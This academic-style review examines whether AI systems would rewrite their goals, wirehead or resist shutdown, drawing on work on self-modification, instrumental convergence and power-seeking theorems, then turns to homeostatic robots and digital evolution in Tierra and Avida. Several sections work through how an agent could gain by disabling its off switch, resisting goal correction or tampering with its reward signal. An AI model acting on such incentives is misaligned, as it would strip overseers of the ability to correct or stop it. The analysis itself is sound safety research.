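Menezes then lets the machine replace its utility function with a constant that scores every arrangement of the tiles as infinity. No solution can score higher, so the machine makes the replacement, leaves the tiles where they are and becomes inert. He thinks the same would happen to any designed superintelligence. Useful work always involves some constraint, such as time or energy, so a function that motivates useful work must have a maximum score, which infinity exceeds. Builders could try to protect the function, but a superintelligence could by definition get around human safeguards, perhaps by persuading someone to make the change.

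Menezes expects evolved minds to behave differently. In his account, their implicit utility function is persistence, and hunger, pain, loneliness and lust are rough guides to it. Natural selection removes variants in which these guides stop working. An evolved superintelligence would therefore keep trying to exist, at our expense if necessary.

Menezes also warns that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it rewrites its own function. The better its builders protect the function, the more time the machine has to start one, so he concludes that good protection makes the machine more dangerous. He uses the term "protection limit" for the intelligence needed to defeat the best human safeguards. A machine below that limit might pursue its goal with disastrous results, such as turning the solar system into paperclips, while a designed machine above it would eventually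 stop.

### Which function judges the rewrite

The infinite score comes from the new function, but the machine has to decide while it still has the old one. Suppose it spends its first move on the rewrite and then stops. The old function scores this at −1, because the machine has used one move and left the tiles out of order. Solving the puzzle scores 98. A machine that compares its options by its present function will therefore solve the puzzle.

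People often reason the same way. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them content to neglect their children, because they judge the pill by what they care about now, not by how they would feel afterwards.

Bill Hibbard had given a formal version of this reply in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that an agent will not modify its utility function if it uses its current one to evaluate the future and changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. He noted that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about machines that rewrite their own code only after proving the rewrite is useful.

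Menezes's conclusion can still hold for machines that calculate differently. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define the differences precisely in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose its utility function, or its policy (the rule for selecting actions), for the next step. They deliberately exaggerate this power by letting the agent make any modification at any time. Utilities and the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later steps, both lie between 0 and 1.

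Let *h*ₖ be everything that has happened up to step *k*, and *u*ₖ the utility function in place at that step. A realistic agent, in their terminology, chooses its first action to maximise the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

It scores the whole future by its present function, *u*₁, and it predicts that future correctly, including how it will behave after any modification. A hedonistic agent instead maximises

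*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

This kind of agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent, like a realistic one, judges the whole future by its current utility function, but it predicts that future as if modifying itself would not change its policy.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. Because of a bug, the program can also send a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. Sending the command is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since 1 is the highest utility available at any step. A realistic agent doesn't send it, because it predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards. An ignorant agent doesn't distinguish between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may harm itself by accident.

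Hibbard had shown only that a realistic agent has at least one optimal policy that avoids harmful modifications. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy avoids them, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because these agents are defined to maximise their original utility. The theorem is still enough to answer Menezes's claim that the constant function is always the best choice. It also weakens his point about safeguards, since a machine that can defeat them may have no reason to.

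### Machines that maximise a signal

A realistic agent can still cheat if its utility function refers to a signal. Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, often uses such a signal. The chess program's original utility function was the reward it received. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not stop the program from tampering with the chessboard software to receive the reward for a win after every move, which is as good as winning under its present utility function.

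They call this wireheading and distinguish it from self-modification, because the agent corrupts its incoming evidence and leaves its utility function alone. The result may be much the same, since the program stops trying to play well. To prevent wireheading, a builder needs a utility function that refers to the game itself. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to do this by scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its raw input.

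A machine that has cheated in either way may remain active. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards and may be hard to stop. In milder cases, it does not care whether it is shut down.

The difference may depend on how the machine scores the time after a shutdown. Suppose it has set its utility to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it expects to score 1 at every step whether or not it is running, its expected total is 100 with or without a shutdown. But if it scores 1 only while it is running, and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown before each later step, its expected total falls to about 50. Removing the risk would then add about 50 points, roughly doubling that total.

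Menezes's other claim, that evolved minds persist, is also doubtful for individuals. People take drugs that produce pleasure without the achievements that pleasure evolved to reward. Natural selection did not give anyone the explicit goal of persisting, and an evolved superintelligence that could rewrite its drives might do so as readily as a designed one. Selection could remove it only after it had done so, and only if it had rivals that had kept their original drives. Selection can also act on designed machines when their owners discard the ones that stop working, so it might give AI systems drives that nobody designed.

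### Survival as a means to something else

A machine that keeps its goal may have a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012, calling it instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that certain things would help an agent achieve almost any goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

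The sliding-block machine scores 98 for solving the puzzle. Suppose it scores 0 for an unfinished puzzle, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is 0.9 × 98, or 88.2. Complete protection against the switch would raise that to 98, so the incentive to gain protection is worth up to 9.8 points.

Now suppose that if someone does switch the machine off, other people or machines will finish the puzzle 90 per cent of the time. Shutdown then costs only a tenth as much, and protection is worth 0.98. In general, if *V* is the value of the task, *q* the chance of shutdown and *r* the chance that others will finish the job, protection is worth

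*q* × (1 − *r*) × *V*

less whatever it costs. Since each move costs a point, the machine would spend up to nine moves on protecting itself in the first case and none in the second.

This calculation assumes that the machine's function gives credit for solving the puzzle, whoever solves it. If the function gave credit only for the machine's own work, *r* would be irrelevant and protection would still be worth 9.8. The calculation also assumes that the machine risks nothing by trying to protect itself. If a failed attempt would make the operators switch it off at once, trying would be worth 98 times the chance of success, which exceeds 88.2 only when that chance is above 90 per cent.

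Zador and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence does not bring a survival instinct, but a machine without that instinct can still have a reason to resist shutdown. The reason comes from its task, so it can be strong or negligible depending on how much work is left and who else can do it.

A realistic agent judges every change by its present utility function. This stops it from giving itself an infinite score, but also gives it a reason to resist correction of its goal. Suppose the builders discover that they meant the numbers to run from bottom to top. By the machine's present function, it would lose 98 points if it let them change that function. Everitt and colleagues mention this problem, and a related one with machines whose utility function is supposed to change as they learn what people value. A realistic agent of this kind might modify itself to stop learning, because by its current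 function later versions would pursue the wrong things.

### How many goals favour staying on

One example cannot show that the incentive is common. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that it is. They were responding partly to writers, including Zador and LeCun, who suspected that people worried about power-hungry machines because they treated machines as human.

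Suppose a machine can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards for these states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the machine maximises its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and a room gets it in the other four, so twice as many reward functions favour staying on. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in one out of every 1,001 assignments.

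Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Their proof takes any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a room. The new function makes staying on better. If every function that favours shutdown has a counterpart like this, those functions cannot be in the majority.

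"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with one possible future has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state with a free choice between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Shutdown leaves only one future, so it has little power. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads straight to the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

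The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully, while real systems rarely behave optimally or observe everything. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to value later rewards, because an agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to keep distant options open.

Even then, more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one route leads to three possible outcomes and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

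### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also asks what an agent would do if its desires were random, and finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligence that maximises expected utility and assigns a desirability to every way the world might turn out. He draws these numbers at random, in a way that favours no world over any other. In a single choice between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Knowing that it is rational therefore does not help to predict whether it would choose to protect itself or to carry on working, if those were the two acts.

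Gallow does find some biases when an agent has more options or makes a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent can take prize *a* today, or wait and choose among *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* on later days. If its desires for all five are random and independent, *a* is the best prize only a fifth of the time, so the agent will usually wait. It is biased towards acts that allow more choices later, and is also more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain.

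The other bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly end up with *a*. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes, and it can reach two of them by keeping its desires. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three. This supports Bostrom's view on goal preservation, though Gallow does not claim that the result holds in every decision.

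He finds no such bias towards survival or resources. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives the round, it chooses again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance is likely to play. The example shows that keeping options open can conflict with staying alive, but it depends on the safe option ending the game. In ordinary life, an agent that stays safe usually has more decisions ahead of it than one that risks death.

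Gallow differs from Turner and colleagues partly over what the random desires are about. In the two-room example, the reward depends only on where the machine ends up, so a room is worth the same whether or not the machine disabled its off switch to get there. Gallow thinks a real agent might also care about the means. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of π may prefer not to interrupt its calculation to disempower humanity. He therefore treats outcomes reached by different acts as different worlds, each with its own random value.

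This makes his result more general, but also less informative about machines with a definite task. An agent with random desires about every detail may hate protecting itself as much as it loves solving puzzles. Menezes's machine has no such aversion, because its function counts only moves and the order of the tiles. The calculation that gave 9.8 points therefore still holds for it, but would fail for a machine that put a value of −10 on interfering with its operators.

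Tarsney tries to recover what is right in the idea of convergent power-seeking while using weaker assumptions than the earlier theorems. He considers agents that can have any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes, and asks what they would do if that function were generated at random. He finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal to some degree, but proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. For example, a machine might have to choose between more computers and more influence over people, and nobody could say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants.

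The ranking becomes more useful when a machine has a good chance of absolute power, because a machine that could bring about any outcome could fully achieve its goal, whatever that was. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore better at predicting the behavior of a machine that could realistically take control of the world than of one choosing between modest advantages. Tarsney does not claim to have defended the whole case for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

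### From useful to pursued

Several critics object to Bostrom's move from the claim that power would be useful to agents to the claim that they will probably pursue it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same objection. An agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. A defender of the argument must therefore show both that machines would find power useful and that they would consider it worth disempowering humanity to get it.

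The objection is strong against any general inference that a machine will do something because it would be useful. It is weaker for a machine with a single goal, such as the puzzle-solver, which has nothing else to sacrifice. The only drawbacks of protecting itself are extra moves and the risk of failure, and either can be small. A machine that also valued its operators' authority would have to consider whether protecting itself undermined that authority.

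Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. Calling something useful for a goal means claiming that it promotes the goal, and he argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of promotion. One family of accounts holds that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some alternative would, so the result depends on the alternative chosen. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the switch raises the puzzle-solver's chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. If the machine could also reach 100 per cent by asking its operators to wait two moves, disabling the switch would add nothing compared with asking.

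Southan, Ward and Semler object specifically to goal preservation in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so abandoning it does not violate this requirement. They conclude that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. For instance, a woman who loses interest in running a marathon makes no mistake when she stops training.

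Their argument depends on a fairly narrow idea of rationality, and a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues does more than that idea requires. It chooses among its options, including abandoning its goal, by their expected scores under its present function. When Menezes's machine chooses, the rewrite scores −1 and the solution 98, and the fact that the machine would not regret the rewrite later makes no difference. The timing problem does apply to agents that give no weight to the future. If a machine chose only by its score on the current move, and could change its function without affecting that score, it would have no reason to keep its goal.

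### Goals that builders choose

Nearly all the formal results treat a machine's goals as random to represent ignorance about them, but builders do not choose goals at random. Gallow notes that a machine trained for a particular task is more likely to have that task as its goal than an arbitrary one, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

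For example, suppose the builders try to remove the puzzle-solver's incentive to protect itself by awarding it 98 points whenever someone switches it off. It then gains nothing by interfering with the switch, because it expects 98 points either way. But if the next puzzle takes 30 moves, solving it earns only 70 points, and the machine will do better by getting someone to switch it off. If the award is 50, it will resist again. The builders would have to award exactly what the machine would otherwise have earned, which they may not know, and even then it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

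The calculation also assumes that the machine maximises a utility function. Some writers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave as if it does, because agents that don't are open to certain losses, but Tarsney is sceptical. Large language models acquire their tendencies through training, not from a written utility function that an observer could read, so experimenters have had to test directly whether these models resist shutdown.

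## Robots built with bodily needs

In all these arguments, a machine starts with a goal, and survival matters only as a means to that goal. Animals' priorities developed in the opposite order, because their ancestors had to stay alive before they could do anything else. Some researchers conclude that a mind with nothing at stake lacks part of what makes natural minds intelligent. Their worry differs from Menezes's prediction that unevolved minds would become inert, because a machine could work tirelessly and still lack that part of intelligence.

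### Intelligence for the control of action

Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that natural intelligence emerged to control action, and that natural selection kept a neural program only to the extent that it regulated behaviour in ways that produced descendants. Selection also tested programs together, because an animal has to act as a whole. For example, halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, Tooby felt both a terror of falling and a need to reach safety, and he could not act on both at once. A brain needs rules for which program takes over, and these are not easy to engineer.

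Even so, Tooby does not want machines to have motives. He writes that turning passive AI systems into motivated ones "would be insane", since people already struggle with one another's conflicting demands. He also thinks evolution has explored only a tiny subset of possible programs, and that engineers could build others that detect relationships nobody has noticed. His account explains why animal minds are organised around action, but it doesn't show that every mind must be. A system can also learn to control its actions without needing to survive. For example, a program that learns chess by playing keeps whatever helps it win, even though losing does it no harm.

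In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, the philosopher Oisin Deery makes the stronger claim that a species' survival needs are both the proper measure of its intelligence and the most fundamental influence on it. Builders would have to give a machine some equivalent of that influence, either by spelling it out or by replicating it, and he thinks it is unclear how they could do either. He concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way an animal is.

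Training is at least a partial reply, because it shapes a machine's abilities by their results, though these are the results its builders care about. The claim about measurement is harder to accept. If each species' own needs set the standard, it is hard to explain why a human is more intelligent than a horseshoe crab, which meets its needs very well. A machine with no survival needs would have no score, so its behavior could not be evidence for or against Deery's conclusion.

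### A body that can fail

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that things have meaning for an organism because it must keep itself going. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the reasoning. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own molecules and the membrane around them, and the bacterium falls apart if this process stops. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. When it swims towards the sugar, it is acting on a standard that comes from its own constitution.

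They use this example to set three conditions for being an autonomous agent. The system must produce or sustain itself, its standards of success must come from that process, and it must be the source of its own interaction with the world. A large language model fails the first two conditions, because people maintain it and train it with an error formula they chose. It partly meets the third when its makers feed its output back into it and connect it to tools.

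Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that giving a robot a body is not enough to make anything matter to it. They consider a robot with two inputs that its designer has labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but a thermostat's reading also affects what the thermostat does, and nobody supposes that a thermostat cares about the temperature. In their view, the labels describe what the designer had in mind and give the robot no motives of its own. They accept that this limitation might not matter to an engineer, since their argument is not about how well the robot works.

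### Machines that regulate themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio wanted to build machines that care about what they do. They observed that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed giving a machine the overriding goal of preserving itself, through a process resembling homeostasis.

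Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the limits that life requires. Man and Damasio hold that in animals with minds, feelings express how well this is going. They proposed using soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, and expected the resulting robots to function better across a range of environments and to have "equivalents to feeling". Experiments can test how well the robots function far more easily than whether they have anything equivalent to feeling.

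A programmer can turn homeostasis into a reward with a formula from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each internal variable has a set point, its ideal value. The drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

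Suppose a robot has one variable, its energy level, with a set point of 100, and the drive is the distance from 100. At level 60, a gain of 30 takes the robot to 90. The distance falls from 40 to 10, so the reward is 30. At level 95, the same gain takes it to 125. The distance rises from 5 to 25, so the reward is −20. A robot rewarded for every unit of energy would receive 30 both times and would never have a reason to stop taking in energy.

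In this simple version, a gain of 30 brings the same reward at level 30 as at level 60. The full formula has two exponents that can correct this. If they make the drive equal to the square of the distance, the reward is 70² − 40², or 3,300, at level 30 but only 40² − 10², or 1,500, at level 60. Food is then more rewarding to a hungrier animal, which fits what experiments on animals suggest.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent maximising this reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can. Let *D*ₜ be the drive at step *t*, and let γ again be the discount factor. In a version with separate time steps, the total reward works out as

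*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *D*₀, its starting point, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later distances small. It gains nothing by starving itself so that it can be rewarded for eating. If it lets the level fall from 100 to 60, it loses 40 points, and restoring the level later earns 40 points discounted for the delay. This holds only if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the distances in between cancel out, and an agent could go to a dangerous extreme and return without losing any reward overall.

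An agent may still have reason to gather resources even if its needs can be fully met. Animals learn to act before a need arises, and Keramati and Gutkin reproduce an example in simulation. When experimenters gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A robot that anticipates its needs in this way might seek control of the charging station even when its battery is full, to prevent a later shortage.

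### A network that adjusts its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested whether vulnerability makes a machine more capable. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it. It first simulated both choices on recent images, and ingested the digit only if the new rate made it more accurate.

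The experimenters then changed the rules during training by swapping labels, so that images of a zero, for example, now counted as nines. They compared their self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and another whose rate varied at random, and ran each 20 times. Without swaps, the constant-rate network was slightly more accurate than the other two. With a swap every 100 images, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. They found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

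These results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world changes quickly, but need probably had little to do with it. An ordinary program that ingests nothing could try a higher and a lower rate on the same recent images and keep the better one, but the experiment did not include such a program. Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. In their published pseudocode, the digit that the network guesses determines how its rate changes, even if the guess is wrong. A network that mistakes a 2 for a 7 therefore gets the effect of a 7, whereas a person who mistakes a toadstool for an edible mushroom can still be poisoned.

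### Hungry agents and their partners

Man and colleagues end their paper by asking what could go wrong with robots optimized for self-preservation. As a remedy, they suggest giving such robots empathy as well. Yoshida and Man tried this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), using simulations modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In the simplest simulation, two agents each have high or low energy. One of them, the possessor, has all the food, and at each step it either eats or feeds its partner. Reinforcement learning trains the possessor with a homeostatic reward under four conditions:

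- Only its own energy affects its reward.
- It can also observe its partner's energy, but its reward does not depend on it.
- Half of its partner's drive counts as its own, though it cannot observe its partner's energy.
- It can observe its partner's energy, and half of its partner's drive counts as its own.

The possessor learned to share only when its partner's drive counted as its own. Just observing that its partner was low on energy did not lead it to share. In a further test, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor and infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression". Pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor only had information about its partner, and between 2,100 and 2,800 when the two drives were coupled. Coupled pairs lasted more than 1,100 steps even with an untrained decoder, which could not read the expressions properly. Yoshida and Man could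 not fully explain this result.

Much of this follows from the reward. When the possessor's energy is low, feeding itself reduces its drive by about 2.9. Under coupling, feeding a partner with low energy reduces the possessor's drive by half as much, so the designers in effect rewarded it for helping. Because all the agents have needs, the experiment cannot show whether a machine with a need outperforms one without. Its more useful lesson is that a machine built to look after itself will not start to look after others merely because it can tell what they need.

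The uncoupled possessors also didn't feed their partners to prolong their own runs. The simulation ends for both agents once either has been low on energy for ten steps in a row, but a possessor had no incentive to prevent this. A possessor that eats at every step stays at high energy, so its drive never changes and its reward is always zero, the same reward it receives after the simulation stops. A homeostatic reward therefore doesn't automatically make an agent value its continued existence.

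### When a need is a real stake

A designer can give a program a number, call it energy and reward the program for keeping it near 100. If nothing else depends on the number, the designer can delete it and the program will run as before. Man and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier homeostatic machines, whose designers chose arbitrary values for them to maintain. The learning rate in their own experiment at least affects how well the network learns afterwards.

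A battery charge is a better candidate for a bodily need, because a robot stops when its battery is empty, regardless of what its program rewards. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes robots that monitor their energy and prioritize staying in operation. Someone chose the battery and wrote the program, but that alone cannot disqualify the need, since animals didn't choose their body temperatures either.

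The enactivists' better objection is that a robot with a flat battery stays intact and works again once charged, whereas a starved bacterium decays. The bacterium also makes the parts it has to maintain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that self-production takes more than a body with sensors and motors, because an organism's cells, hormones and organs respond to any change that threatens its survival. A need chosen by a designer can therefore be a real stake if failing to meet it damages the machine, but present robots have much less at stake than a bacterium does. This is probably an engineering limit, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) allows that artificial systems may eventually partly produce their own organisation.

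### Skill without a stake

Machines have already acquired many abilities that sceptics once thought depended on a living body. Barandiaran and Almendros recall that sceptics expected open conversation and humour to require a common sense that only embodied creatures could have. They write that language models hold conversations that people cannot distinguish from human ones, explain jokes, pass common-sense tests designed to defeat them, and often outperform average specialists at particular medical tasks.

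Barandiaran and Almendros found that the models were weaker at long tasks when nobody corrected them, because errors accumulate. A program that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. They also observed that a model may not detect its mistakes until someone asks, and attributed this to its lack of standards of its own. If they are right, models without needs should continue to have difficulty when they have to act for themselves.

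Barandiaran and Almendros's own survey gives a reason to doubt that need is what is missing. Asking a model to check its output and correct its mistakes greatly improves its performance, and makers now build such checks into some models without giving them needs. When they wrote, models still scored far below people on tests of acting independently, but the two considered it an open question whether models could at least behave as if they were agents. A robot that monitors its own wear and energy may well last longer than one that does not, but that advantage too could come from the monitoring rather than from having anything at stake.

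Limits might make a mind more capable even if bodily needs do not. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue that because the brain has little energy and slow neurons, people have to learn from one or two examples and break large problems into smaller ones. If so, builders could get some of the same benefits by restricting a machine's memory, data or power, without making it want to survive.

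### Feeling and meaning

None of these achievements shows that a machine feels anything or that its work means anything to it, so enactivists can accept them all. *A Matter of Time* grants that current AI may acquire impressive skill without having to secure its own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents but stress how much they can do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* finds no reason to attribute feelings to AI now or in the foreseeable future. A language model is inactive between inputs, so it has no ongoing activity to disturb, and writing that something makes it anxious does not change its internal functioning. However, those words remain in the conversation and influence what the model writes next. The argument also assumes that feeling depends on regulating a body. People who think the right kind of information processing is enough will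 reject that assumption, and a machine's success or failure at its tasks cannot settle the disagreement.

Man and Damasio's proposal faces the same difficulty. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the idea is that a robot able to sense danger to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety. But a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and we can explain that without assuming it has feelings. A soft robot that protected and repaired itself much more skilfully might feel pain when damaged, or it might only have a better control program.

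## Computer programs that copy themselves and mutate

A homeostatic robot has needs because its designer built them in. Programs that copy themselves into a limited memory, with occasional errors, face a similar pressure even if nobody has programmed needs into them. Programs that copy themselves well fill the memory and displace those that copy badly. This meets Lewontin's conditions, so software can evolve by natural selection without a body or a metabolism.

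### Tierra

The best-known example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions, each a simple command such as adding one to a number or jumping to another part of a program. Memory serves as living space and processor time as energy. The programs take short turns on the processor. Each program uses its turns to copy itself into free memory, and the finished copy then gets turns of its own.

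The system deliberately introduces copying errors, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. More rarely, it flips bits elsewhere in memory or makes an instruction misfire. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves towards the front of the queue.

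Ray gave the programs no task. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues treat this kind of system as a digital form of natural selection. They contrast it with the more common method, which resembles horse breeding. In that method, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each variant, and the computer breeds from the highest scorers.

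Ray started Tierra with a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory, and calls a routine that copies its instructions one at a time. The first copy takes 839 processor steps. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 of these programs fill the available memory, and the reaper starts removing them.

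### Parasites

An earlier system, Core World, had collapsed because its programs copied code into one another until none of them could reproduce. Ray therefore gave each program sole permission to write in its own block of memory. Programs could still read and run their neighbours' code, and parasites evolved that did so.

One kind of parasite arises when a single bit flips in the marker for the ancestor's copying routine, making that marker identical to the one at the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and passes on only those 45, which do not include the copying routine. Its offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when one searches for the missing routine, the search extends into nearby memory, and if a neighbour has the routine, the parasite runs it there. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps.

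A parasite does not directly damage its host, but it multiplies faster because it has less code to copy. Parasites cannot replace the hosts entirely, because they stop reproducing when no host is within reach, and the hosts then recover. In some runs, 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to the parasites, and occasionally 51-instruction parasites overcame that resistance.

Ray also found hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a community of closely related programs. Some of these shrank to 61 instructions by depending on similar neighbours to pass control back to them. Programs of 27 instructions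 then invaded by sitting between two such neighbours and capturing control as it passed between them.

Some limits on these programs came from the shortage of memory and processor time, and others were strategic, meaning they came from other programs. As with the peacock's tail, an engineer could not have removed the strategic limits by improving one individual. But Ray controlled the whole computer, so he could have stopped the parasites by forbidding programs to run one another's code.

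The parasites also kept the community varied. Ray turned mutation off and started a run with self-copying programs of 20 different sizes. After 30 million steps, only eight sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite at the start, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

### Shorter programs

Selection also made the programs copy themselves faster. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, a shorter one finishes its copy sooner. In later runs, the 80-instruction ancestor had descendants of only 22 instructions, which copied themselves in 146 steps.

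Ray reported further runs in *Complex Structures* (1995), using a different instruction set and an ancestor 82 instructions long. Its descendants shrank to as few as 23 instructions within 400 generations. In other runs they stopped shrinking at 24, 26, 35 or 43, and running the system longer brought no significant improvement.

The longest of these programs had the most elaborate copying loops. The ancestor's loop copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and went back to the start. The programs of 35 and 43 instructions copied three instructions in each pass through the loop, which reduced the overhead. The 43-instruction program took 3.3 steps to copy each instruction, while the 23-instruction programs took about 5. Ray therefore questioned the obvious explanation that the longer programs were stuck at a local optimum.

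But selection acts on the time taken to make a whole copy. The 43-instruction program needed 143 steps, while a 24-instruction program from another run needed only 95. The longer program was efficient in one respect but still stuck at a slower copying time. Evolving populations of animals or software can get trapped in this way.

### A complex function in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether self-copying programs could evolve something more complicated than faster copying. They used a system called Avida, in which a program can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

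The hardest function, EQU (short for "equals"), compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, and a program needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU. Performing EQU multiplied the processor time a program received by 32, while each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

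Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed, and 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations. None of these evolved it, although they produced nearly twice as many different programs on average.

No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. When the experimenters withheld the reward for one or two of them, 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent) still evolved EQU, compared with 46 per cent when every function earned a reward. The difference may be due to chance.

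In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the whole line of descent. EQU appeared in the 111th program in the line that differed from its parent. That program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. The previous step had cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the experimenters reversed it. Only two programs ever had that harmful combination of instructions, so the line that led to EQU could easily have died out.

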